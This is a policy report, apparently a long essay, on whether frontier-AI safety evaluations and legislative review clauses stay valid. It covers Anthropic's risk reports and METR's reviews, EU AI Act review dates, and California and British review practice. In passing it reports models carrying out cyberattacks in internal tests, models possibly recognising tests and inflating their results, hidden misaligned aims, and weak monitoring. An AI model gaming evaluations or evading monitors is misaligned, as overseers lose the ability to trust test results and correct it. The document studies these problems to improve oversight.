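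On 14 August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap, unnoticed for eleven months, in its classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests). On these accounts, neither revision resulted from a model scoring too high on a scheduled test.

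The two misalignment ratings are not strictly comparable. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called the threat "sabotage", while the August edition called it "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and rearranged the argument. This is some evidence against routinisation, since staff filling in a template would have kept the old headings. But these revisions also make it harder to tell how much of the change in rating was due to the models.

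Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its misalignment rating on eight claims. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to be good at causing harm without being noticed. It also thinks that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without anybody knowing. If one were, the company thinks its safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. The other claims cover narrower kinds of misalignment, deliberate tampering, and whether the company has considered the right threats.

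Anthropic concludes that severe hidden misalignment in its current models is "very unlikely". It bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training methods designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of the finished models. It rates the problem "unlikely" on two of these grounds and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Drawing a stronger conclusion from all four is sensible if no two of them could mislead for the same reason. But a model that recognises tests could make its own results look good, and if earlier models did the same, Anthropic's experience with them would be misleading too. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

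The conclusion also depends heavily on what the models can do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful hidden aims, a 5% chance that it could act on them unnoticed, and a 20% chance that the remaining safeguards would fail. If these are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1%. If the next model has an 80% chance of being able to act unnoticed, the chance of disaster rises to 1.6%, even though the company's training and safeguards are as good as before.

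In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

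The review was fairly light. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR's next assessment went deeper, but the public saw less of the evidence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. This is much better than omitting evidence without explanation, but other researchers cannot check the reasoning.

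### Thresholds that change

A company that often rewrites its thresholds may be learning from evidence, or it may be moving a limit that its models are about to reach. Anthropic's change to its threshold for automated AI research looks more like learning. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR objected that the company's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. By August Anthropic had rewritten the threshold and, according to SiliconANGLE, was looking for "a doubling of the pace of progress" compared with the pace before AI sped up the work. This could happen while people were still doing much of the research, so the new threshold covers the case METR raised, whether or not METR's objection prompted the change.

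In August, Anthropic concluded that it had not reached its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

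A company that mainly wanted to avoid its own rules would probably have chosen a threshold it could not reach within three months. This isn't conclusive, because the old threshold might have applied even sooner. Applying both thresholds to the same models would show which was stricter.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework fits the less favourable reading better. The company added a provision allowing it to adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported in the system card for its deep research tool that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The company therefore gave itself a way to relax the requirements at about the time they were likely to become a burden.

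Under conditions it set itself, OpenAI could use the provision only after confirming that the risks had changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and judging that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also decide whether those conditions were met. One can reasonably argue that a company's restraint achieves little if a rival already sells the same capability without safeguards. But Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their risk against their competitors', standards could fall across the industry without any company appearing to fall behind.

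Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They recommend change logs because outsiders otherwise struggle to tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Anthropic's August report lists the policy changes since the previous edition. A log would be more useful if it also included the latest test results under the old rule, so that readers could see whether the company had changed a threshold just before crossing it.

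### How often a result changes a release

No one seems to have published a count of releases that a safety evaluation delayed or stopped. Bengio and colleagues report the clearest evidence of an effect, which is that companies added extra safeguards to their models in 2025 after inconclusive biology tests. The companies still put those models on sale.

METR's reviews of the risk reports mostly came too late to affect the models they covered, but they did affect the documents. METR reviewed the February report's section on AI research in May. Its two reviews of the August report appeared in October and November, after Anthropic had published a system card for Mythos 5.1. METR wrote two versions of its May review, one for the report as first received and one for the changes Anthropic planned to make. METR (2026) had done the same in March for a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude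 Opus 4.6.

The 2025 biology decisions show that a test that can no longer rule out danger is still useful if the company treats an unclear result as a reason for caution. In the virology example, a company that adds safeguards unless a test rules out the danger would add them to the third model. A company that adds them only when a test proves the danger would release that model without adding any. Saturation therefore makes the first company more careful, but leaves the second with almost nothing to stop a release. A law that only requires companies to describe their evaluations permits either approach.

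Delays are harder to count than safeguards because the public seldom knows when a company had planned to release a model. A company could record the planned date and safeguards before testing began and publish that record with the system card. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial before seeing its results. Outsiders could then compare the plan with the release and see whether there had been a delay, though they would still have to find out whether the safety tests or an ordinary software problem caused it.

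## What the review clauses in European and American AI laws cover

Anthropic and OpenAI revised their own tests and thresholds when they saw a reason to. A legislature that doesn't want to rely on voluntary revisions can write a review clause, which requires an authority to reassess a rule by a set date. The EU's AI Act schedules a series of such reviews, and California requires a much narrower one every year. Most of these reviews concern which AI systems and companies the law should cover or how well officials enforce it, and very few require anyone to check whether the tests detect danger.

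### Europe's calendar

The European Commission's *Article 112*, an online copy of the AI Act's main review clause, assigns every review to the Commission itself.

| Due | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to change the list of banned AI practices or the list of high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The broad areas that high-risk uses fall into, transparency duties, supervision, the powers of the AI Office, voluntary codes of conduct, and standards for energy-efficient models |
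| 2 August 2029 | The whole Act, including whether a new EU agency should help to enforce it |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement during the Act's first years |

The Commission must repeat most of the 2028 and 2029 reviews every three or four years. It reports its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, and must propose amendments if it decides they are necessary.

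The yearly review doesn't cover the duty to evaluate frontier models. The first review certain to cover it is the review of the whole Act, due four years after the duty began. Models went from getting most questions on Humanity's Last Exam wrong to getting most right in less than half that time. The Commission can review the duty sooner, but Article 112 doesn't require it to.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept the same review dates, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke. The amendments postponed the duties on high-risk systems, so the reviewers will have less evidence to work with. Duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

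| Months of experience with the duties | By the 2028 reviews, old dates | By the 2028 reviews, new dates | By the 2029 review, new dates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Listed high-risk uses | 24 | 8 | 20 |
| AI in regulated products | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Frontier models | 36 | 36 | 48 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The 2028 reports must give particular attention to the standards adopted under the Act, but companies may have used few of them by then.

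### The first yearly review

The European Commission published the first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May 2026. It covers only the two lists, so it does not deal with the evaluation of frontier models.

The Commission was willing to consider a new ban, which needs legislation, if a practice undermined EU values or rights, the existing bans did not cover it, and other EU laws left a gap. The Commission can change the high-risk list itself. It can add a use if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To remove one, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection, so a use whose risk nobody has studied stays on the list.

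The Commission consulted the member states first. Most of those at the meeting saw no need to change the bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many took the same view of the high-risk list. Their main reason was that the rules were too new to judge, because the bans had applied only since February 2025 and nobody was enforcing them yet.

A public consultation drew 547 responses. Slightly more than 10% proposed further bans, and about 20% proposed additions to the high-risk list. The Commission counted everyone who had not commented on a list as satisfied with it. But the consultation was mainly about how to apply the high-risk rules, so some respondents may not have commented on the lists because they were focused on other issues.

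The Commission then used a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The database uses AI to collect reports, largely from the news, and held 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about a tenth involved regulated products such as medical devices and self-driving cars. The Commission looked more closely at about 30% of the incidents, or roughly 1,140. Two-thirds of those concerned the bans and one-third the high-risk areas.

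This exercise could show whether the Act covered a kind of harm, but not whether its requirements would prevent that harm. The Commission wrote that incidents involving regulated products were "expected to be mitigated" once the rules for those products applied. That may be true, but the incidents are not evidence for it, because companies were not yet required to carry out the assessments.

Once the duties begin, reviewers could use the same database for a better check. Suppose journalists report 100 cases of discriminatory hiring software in 2029, and 90 involve software that had passed its required assessment. If 90% of all hiring software had passed, the assessment would seem to make no difference. If only half had passed, the assessed software would be doing worse than the rest, and the Commission would have to find out why. The reviewers would need to know how many systems had passed,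 which they can't learn from news reports alone.

The review did find one potential gap, which the Commission said it would analyse further. The bans did not cover AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The nearest bans concern systems that manipulate or exploit people into harmful behaviour, and the victims of a deepfake have not been manipulated into anything. The July amendments added two bans to the same article, and these have applied since 2 December. The European Parliament dates the adoption of the amendments to 29 May, nine days after the Commission's report, so the review probably did not prompt them.

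The Commission listed other concerns for monitoring, including chatbots that offer emotional support. One member state suggested banning AI intended to create or spread malware. The Commission thought other laws covered this sufficiently but agreed to keep monitoring it. This suggestion was probably the closest the review came to the catastrophic risks for which developers test frontier models.

The Commission concluded that it could evaluate the bans more substantively only once they had applied for at least a year. They had applied for more than fifteen months when the report appeared, but the Commission had collected its evidence between May and July 2025, when the bans were three to five months old, and then took ten months to publish. The next yearly assessment is due in 2026, and the Commission plans to gather data for it with national authorities. It could learn more even by asking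 the same questions, as long as it used more recent evidence.

### The code of practice for frontier models

The code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they meet their duties, has its own review. The European Commission promises in its *General FAQ* that the AI Office, its unit for enforcing these rules, "will review the code at least every two years". The code came out on 10 July 2025, so the first review should take place by July 2027. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced that the review has begun.

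The Act requires the AI Office only to encourage and facilitate a review of the code "as appropriate", so the Commission could probably lengthen the promised interval between reviews without new legislation. The Commission gives three reasons it might update the code: new technology, changes in the risks, and experience with the rules. Evidence that a recommended evaluation method had stopped working would seem to fit any of them.

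The European Commission's publications so far explain the code without questioning it. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal analysis of one commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. This will help companies that are unsure what the commitment means, but a reviewer would also need to know whether companies that assigned these responsibilities then managed risk better.

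The review of the code matters more because Europe has no standard for testing frontier models, and the Commission had not asked for one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. For now, revising the code is the most direct way to change what Europe expects of a frontier evaluation.

A revision would not automatically bind the companies that signed the first version. The Commission will invite them to sign the new text, and they may leave the code at any time. A company outside the code can expect more requests for information, which is a reason to stay. Even so, the AI Office may hesitate to make the code much stricter if it fears that an important developer would leave.

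Two years is also a long time in this field. A policy paper on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, recommended regular updates, perhaps every two years, so that companies could plan. It also proposed letting the Commission make emergency updates that take effect immediately, but only in very rare cases. Emergency updates would suit a sudden discovery, such as that models had learned to recognise a widely used test. They would help less with a test that was slowly becoming too easy, because that might never count as an emergency.

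### A form for assessing rights

The Act also requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. The duty applies to public bodies, providers of public services, and certain financial companies, such as banks that use AI to score borrowers. It was due to begin in August 2026 but now starts on 2 December 2027.

The AI Office has already drafted a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027. The EU's rights agency contributed to the draft. Its questions follow the structure of the Act and are meant to "simplify compliance". Once the AI Office has finished the template, organisations will have to use it and send the results to a national authority. The Commission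 will then turn the template into an automated tool on its website.

The government plans to supply forms, software and databases, all of which tend to make a requirement harder to change. The tool should save small public bodies a lot of trouble and make answers easier to compare by putting them in one format. But an organisation can also complete an easy form without much thought. It must update its assessment when it considers that something relevant has changed, so an organisation that has stopped paying attention may never see a reason to update it.

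The AI Office is at least trying out the draft form first, and has asked organisations to volunteer by 4 December to apply it to one of their own systems. If volunteers report only whether the questions were clear and how long they took to answer, the trial will improve the form but not test whether its results are valid. With a small addition, the trial could have two teams assess the same system separately. If one team found a serious risk of discrimination and the other found none, the result would depend on who filled in the form, much as the toxicity test's results depended on which laboratory ran it.

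Better questions would not answer every criticism of the rights assessment. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, objects to the duty's "limited scope" and "minimal procedural safeguards", which come from the Act itself. Article 112 sets no separate date for reviewing the assessment, so the first review that must cover it is the general one in 2029, when it will have been in use for about 20 months.

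### California reviews its definitions

California's review clause is much shorter than Europe's. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.law, requires the state's Department of Technology to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

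These definitions can go out of date. If a new method let a company train an equally dangerous model with a fifth of the computing power, the company could fall below the law's threshold and would not have to publish anything. Better evaluations would not help if the law did not cover the model.

In making its recommendations, the department must consider thresholds used elsewhere and the views of academics, industry and others. It must also consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can check who is covered. Finally, it must assess "recent evidence and developments" relevant to the law's purposes. That wording is broad enough to include evidence that the companies' evaluations are failing, but the recommendations concern only the three definitions.

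The department cannot change the definitions by itself. Earlier drafts of the law would have let the attorney general do so by regulation, but the final version leaves any change to the legislature, according to *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Elected politicians therefore decide who has to comply, but they may not act on a good recommendation.

Outsiders will at least be able to see whether the department reports on time, because California keeps a public register of reports owed to the legislature. The register's entry for this requirement, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists a due date for every year from 2027 to 2039 and no end date. As of August 2026, no report was on file, but the first was not due for more than four months.

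The same section of the law requires the attorney general to report each year on what whistleblowers at AI companies have disclosed. An employee might well be the first to know that a test had stopped working. The legislature will receive only anonymous, aggregated information, without trade secrets or anything that could endanger security, so it may learn that employees have raised concerns about testing but not which test concerned them or why.

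Neither report is a general check on whether companies obey the law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for having "no systematic way to verify compliance" and says the state will have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York City relied on complaints to enforce its bias audit requirement and received very few.

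### Audits in Illinois and an expiry date in Congress

Yearly outside audits will begin in Illinois in 2028, giving the state the systematic check that California lacks. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, companies must also update their frameworks annually, the state's emergency management agency will issue guidance and prepare yearly reports, and the law exempts some of the information from public records requests.

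The audits check compliance, so how much they reveal will depend on what each company has promised. If a company promises in its framework only to run fifty hacking exercises, the auditor can confirm that it ran them. A promise to have outside experts try each year to get a better result with other tools would make the company look for faults in its own test, and the auditor could check that this happened. The Illinois law largely lets companies decide whether to make such a promise. Doing so brings more work and more legal risk, so competition could push companies to leave it out.

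New York's law has no audit of this kind, but Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 that a new office in the state's financial regulator would assess large developers and issue yearly reports. Its staff could ask whether the safety evaluations are valid if they had the expertise and wanted to.

A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators than any of these, because the rule ends unless they renew it. In 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for a federal AI evaluation programme with an expiry date. Supporters would eventually have to persuade Congress that the programme was worth keeping. But a useful programme could lapse because Congress was busy or divided, and developers that disliked it would only have to wait for it to expire.

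### How much room there is for validity

The table sorts the main provisions by what they oblige the reviewer to examine.

| Provision | Reviewer | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, yearly review | European Commission | Scope |
| AI Act, 2028 reviews | European Commission | Mainly scope and supervision |
| AI Act, 2029 review | European Commission | The whole Act; validity possible |
| AI Act, 2031 review | European Commission | Enforcement |
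| Code of practice, two-yearly review | AI Office | The code; validity possible |
| Code of practice, yearly framework assessment | The developer | Compliance and validity |
| California, yearly review | Department of Technology | Scope |
| Illinois, yearly audit | Outside auditor | Compliance |

Article 112 uses the words "impact and effectiveness" once, in reference to voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that are not high-risk. It contains no equally explicit instruction to study the effectiveness of the compulsory evaluations.

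The 2029 review could still include the evaluations, since it covers the whole Act. In deciding whether to propose amendments, the Commission must also take into account the effect of AI systems on health, safety and fundamental rights. A serious study of those effects would probably have to consider whether the evaluations had helped. But the more specific instructions for 2029 concern how to organise enforcement, so a Commission short of time or evidence could follow them and say little about the evaluations.

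The clearest exception is a duty that developers accept when they sign the code of practice. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), they must assess their own safety frameworks at least once a year after a model goes on the market, and sooner after a serious incident or a significant change in the risks. The assessment covers both their "adherence" to the framework and its "adequacy", meaning whether its procedures deal with the risks effectively. A developer that had honestly run the fifty hacking exercises would pass on adherence but should fail on adequacy.

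Other parts of the code also address faulty tests. Developers must leave a margin, when deciding how much risk to accept, for the limits of their methods, including the chance that testers failed to bring out everything a model can do. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safety restrictions, and must not retaliate against those who test in good faith and publish their findings. An outsider with that access could do what the researcher in the hacking example did.

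The weakness is that the developer judges its own adequacy. Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that developers still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices that would make them visible without prescribing them. If one developer stopped testing after a week and another after three months, the AI Office could at least ask the first one why.

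Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures without waiting for a review. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the Office evaluated a model itself and found a dangerous ability that the developer's tests had missed, it would have direct evidence about the validity of those tests.

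Incident reports can provide similar evidence. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes how the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after safety incidents at both companies. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Asking how the risk assessments had changed is close to asking why the earlier ones had not prevented the incidents.

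An open letter from three campaign groups, summarised in the same newsletter, urges the EU to go further and enable officials to verify evaluation results and computing power figures. The groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Confirming a reported score would still be a compliance check, but staff who could rerun a test could also try a harder one.

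The reviews and the incident reports are poorly matched. The Commission must review the list of high-risk systems every year, but according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, companies don't have to report serious incidents involving those systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Frontier developers already have to report serious incidents, but their evaluation duty has no yearly review. The Commission could partly correct this by using the frontier reports when it reviews the code.

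In America, the main counter-argument is that disclosure itself can lead to better rules. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents California's law as a model for transparency that generates evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 writers led by Singer and published by the Carnegie Endowment, develops this argument. Because companies know the most about their models, the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims about the risks and about how well the practices work, and legislators can later use what is learned to write better rules.

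On this view, it matters less that California's review clause covers only three definitions, because the whole law is a way for the legislature to find out what to require next. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because if four developers publish their methods and one finds a danger that the other three missed, the legislature learns something about which method to trust. A law that prescribed a single test in 2025 would not have allowed this comparison.

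But evidence alone doesn't change a rule. OFHEO published every equation in its stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, yet did not change the equations before the companies failed. In California's law, ARI sees no systematic verification, while the Carnegie report describes government bodies with the power to verify. Both can be right if officials have the power to check but no duty to use it regularly. The Carnegie report also states that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

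They also expect the state's first decisions, such as how detailed frameworks should be, to shape how it manages risk "for years to come". If they are right, California has good reason to look for faults in those decisions early. The Department of Technology could use its first report to describe any faults it notices, but the law only requires it to assess whether the right companies are covered.

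## How often legal duties to review rules are carried out

California's first report on the definitions in its AI law is due on 1 January 2027, and the European Commission is supposed to keep reviewing the AI Act into the 2030s. The record of other laws suggests that many of these reviews will be late. In Britain and the EU, officials have met fewer than half of the deadlines that watchdogs checked, and even reviews finished on time often lead to no changes.

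### What happens if officials do nothing

A review clause can require one review or a series, while a sunset clause ends the rule unless someone renews it. The choice between the two clauses matters most when officials miss the deadline, as a hypothetical AI test introduced in 2027 illustrates.

| Design | What officials should do | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One-off review | Review the test by 2032 | The test continues, with no later deadline |
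| Repeating review | Review the test by 2032, 2037 and so on | The test continues, and the next deadline is in 2037 |
| Sunset clause | Renew the test by 2034 if they want to keep it | The test ends in 2034 |

British ministers who regulate business through secondary legislation (detailed rules issued under an Act of Parliament) must generally include a review clause or explain why one isn't appropriate. The clause leads to a "post-implementation review", which assesses whether the rule has met its objectives and whether those objectives still matter. *RPC Case Histories* (2025), by the Regulatory Policy Committee, the watchdog that checks the quality of these reviews, describes a first review within five years and further ones every five years. However, *Are regulations achieving their objectives?* (Gibson and Kenche, 2023) calls the British approach "once-and-you-are-done". Stephen Gibson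 chairs the committee, so he should know how departments treat the clause.

The coalition government that took office in 2010 combined two of the designs. Departments usually had to review a new rule within five years, and the rule expired after seven at most, so a department that wanted to keep it had a strong reason to do the review. Gibson and Kenche argue that ministers may still extend a popular rule without reviewing it, and that an expiry date after the government's term gives them little reason to act. Departments may still use sunset clauses but don't have to.

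American states tried sunset clauses on a larger scale. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976, and most other states copied it within about five years. These laws mainly put expiry dates on agencies and licensing boards, not on individual rules. Several states later repealed or suspended their laws because the reviews took up a lot of legislators' time and closed few important agencies.

### Overdue reviews in Britain

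Gibson and Kenche report that British departments had completed fewer than 40% of their reviews on time since 2018. Most of the British figures come from Gibson's committee, but a separate watchdog, the Office for Environmental Protection, reported similar findings. It examined reviews of environmental laws, including 12 due from the business department. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews*, the department had completed two on time and four late, and had not published the other six.

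In April 2025 the Regulatory Policy Committee tried to embarrass departments into catching up by publishing a league table of those behind on their evaluations (*RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation*, 2025). By late July the transport department had completed 26 of its 36 overdue reviews, according to the committee's *Update on progress against departments evaluation commitments* (2025). The publicity seems to have hurried the department along, though some of these reviews may have been nearly ready.

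The effect then faded. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) shows that the number of overdue reviews fell from more than 80 in April 2025 to 47 in December. It was still 47 in May 2026, because new reviews were becoming overdue as fast as departments finished old ones. By late November it had fallen to 40, according to Gibson's *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* (2026). The energy department had cleared its backlog. The housing department had promised to do the same by November but still had all six of its overdue reviews, and the Food Standards Agency had made no progress on its six.

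A smaller backlog does not necessarily mean that departments are meeting their deadlines. If 40 reviews come due each year and every one is a year late, about 40 will be overdue at any time. If every one is six months late, the backlog falls to 20, although every review is still late. The backlog can also fall without anyone completing a review. One case dropped off the science department's list after new legislation took effect, and one of the Treasury's turned out to concern a rule that a financial committee already reviewed every year. The government's tracker, *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2026* (2026), describes its data as "not definitive".

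### Overdue reviews in Europe and narrow duties elsewhere

The European Court of Auditors (*Ex-post review of EU legislation*, 2018) examined a sample of 133 reviews by four European Commission departments from 2013 to 2016. Of the 85 whose timing it assessed, 69 were late. The average delay was just over a year, and the Commission rarely explained delays to Parliament or the Council. A similar delay would push the review of the whole AI Act from August 2029 into the second half of 2030.

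Some delay in reviewing a law is sensible, because member states often apply the law late or send their data late, and Commission guidance recommends at least three full years of data before an evaluation. By that standard, the AI Act's 2028 reviews will come much too early to evaluate the duties for high-risk systems, which will have applied for at most eight months. The auditors also thought the Commission's system compared well with those of most member states.

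Later figures from the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board look better, but they measure only how often the Commission evaluated an existing law before proposing to change it. The share was 50% in 2016, 75% in 2017, 72% in 2021 and almost 90% in 2022. The count excludes laws that nobody plans to change, so the Commission could score 100% while leaving an outdated test unreviewed for decades.

The Commission may also evaluate the old law and assess the new proposal at the same time. Gibson and Kenche report eight standalone evaluations in 2022, compared with 70 impact assessments (forecasts of what a proposed law would cost and achieve). Officials who are drafting a replacement may find it hard to conclude that the old law was working. In the two combined exercises that the Court of Auditors could examine from start to finish, the timing made the evaluation less useful.

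Many governments don't require reviews of most laws. Of the 38 member countries that the OECD's *Ex post evaluation* covers, seven require periodic evaluation of all primary laws (those that a legislature passes), and four more require it for all major ones. Another 13 require it for some laws, and 14 have no requirement. The average score for the quality of countries' evaluation systems, on the OECD's scale from 0 to 4, rose from 0.89 in 2014 to 1.34 in 2024. Most of that increase came from better methods, openness and oversight, and countries hardly expanded the duty to evaluate.

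Section 610 of the US Regulatory Flexibility Act requires federal agencies to review rules within ten years, but only those with a "significant economic impact" on a "substantial number" of small businesses or other small organisations. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, has repeatedly pointed out that the Act doesn't define these terms. One agency may therefore review a rule that another would consider exempt, without either clearly breaking the law. A rule requiring only the largest AI developers to run a test would probably fall outside section 610, however much the test cost them.

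### Reviews that change nothing

A review achieves little if nobody acts on it. Gibson and Kenche quote the Regulatory Policy Committee's view that British reviews "very rarely" lead to changes to the rules. According to the OECD's *Regulatory Policy Outlook* (2025), just under half of member countries report an evaluation that led to a tangible improvement, though a single example may be enough for a country to be counted.

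Leaving a rule unchanged can be the right decision, since a review may find that the rule works. The Regulatory Policy Committee's more serious complaint, in *From review to reform* (2026), is that in "many cases" a review made a well-supported recommendation to amend a regulation and no action followed. The committee wants every such recommendation to have a timetable and a named official or team responsible for it.

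Sometimes the government makes its decision before the review is ready. In February 2021 British ministers decided to raise the compulsory charge for plastic bags from 5p to 10p and extend it to small shops. The review of the 5p charge, which should have informed that decision, came three months later, and the committee rated it "not fit for purpose".

In November 2013 the European Commission published a review of car regulation which acknowledged that the official emissions test might not fully represent real driving, and that cars on the road could therefore pollute more than the legal limit. Two months later it published an impact assessment for a new law on vehicle emissions. The Court of Auditors found that this assessment had not taken the review into account. The "Dieselgate" scandal broke in September 2015, when American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that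 recognised the laboratory test and cut emissions during the test.

The 2013 review questioned whether a required test was valid, which most of the reviews in AI law don't ask officials to do. It did not discover Volkswagen's cheating, and a more realistic laboratory test might not have stopped the company either, because it could have programmed its software to recognise that test too. But anyone who followed up the review by measuring cars on ordinary roads would have had a good chance of noticing that their emissions differed from the laboratory results. AI evaluators face a similar problem with models that recognise a test.

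Of the 88 Commission reviews that the auditors assessed, 79 indicated an outcome or next steps, but none of the four departments routinely reported on whether it had taken those steps. Within six months of publication, the European Parliament had reacted to only 17 of 77 reports and the Council to only 27, though they may have used others later.

Compulsory reviews may lead to less change than voluntary ones. In *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), the GAO looked at reviews by nine federal agencies between 2001 and 2006. The compulsory reviews mostly ended without change, while the voluntary ones led to action more often. This is partly to be expected, because agencies are more likely to choose rules they already suspect are faulty. Compulsory reviews have the advantage of covering rules that nobody suspects, which may include a test that everyone passes.

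### Why reviewers often can't reach a conclusion

A reviewer who starts five years after a rule took effect needs to know what conditions were like before it, but often nobody has kept a record. The Court of Auditors checked 102 EU laws, and 73 had a clause requiring member states to collect data. Of the 80 completed reviews it examined, two-thirds reported limitations in their data. Fewer than half of OECD countries require officials who draft a rule to specify how they will measure its progress. In Britain, the Regulatory Policy Committee has rated more than one in five monitoring plans as weak or very weak.

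The *Regulatory Policy Outlook* describes a British review of a regulation on microchips for dogs. The regulation was meant to reunite more lost dogs with their owners, reduce abuse, and improve public safety and breeding conditions. The review found that more dogs were getting home and that local authorities were saving money, but it found no evidence that the regulation had achieved its other aims. The missing evidence could mean that microchips did not reduce abuse, or that nobody had measured abuse well enough to tell.

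Even with good records, a reviewer needs a comparison group, as the dispute over Japan's neuroblastoma screening showed. A government usually loses its best chance of having one if it applies a rule to everyone on the same day.

The department that wrote a rule usually reviews it too. Gibson and Kenche warn that this may encourage self-serving reports, and that officials may avoid collecting awkward evidence. An independent body can check the quality of the review, as Gibson's committee does in Britain, but it still depends on the department's data. In the United States, the reviewers often work for a new president who opposed the rule from the beginning. They have less reason to protect the rule, but they may be biased against it.

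A British department that ignores a review deadline faces no penalty. Somebody could ask a court to intervene, but Gibson and Kenche think few people have both the motive and the money. Ministers and civil servants also advance their careers through new policies, so they have an incentive to postpone a review that might expose an old mistake.

Australia has done much better, completing close to 100% of its required reviews. The prime minister presses ministers who are late, and an official body publishes a list of the reviews they still have to do. Australia also has fewer reviews to complete, because it mainly requires them for rules that have a substantial or widespread economic impact or were adopted without a proper impact assessment. Britain has considered applying extra scrutiny to new proposals from departments with overdue reviews. This might speed up the reviews, but departments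 might also respond by promising fewer of them.

### Planning for new evidence

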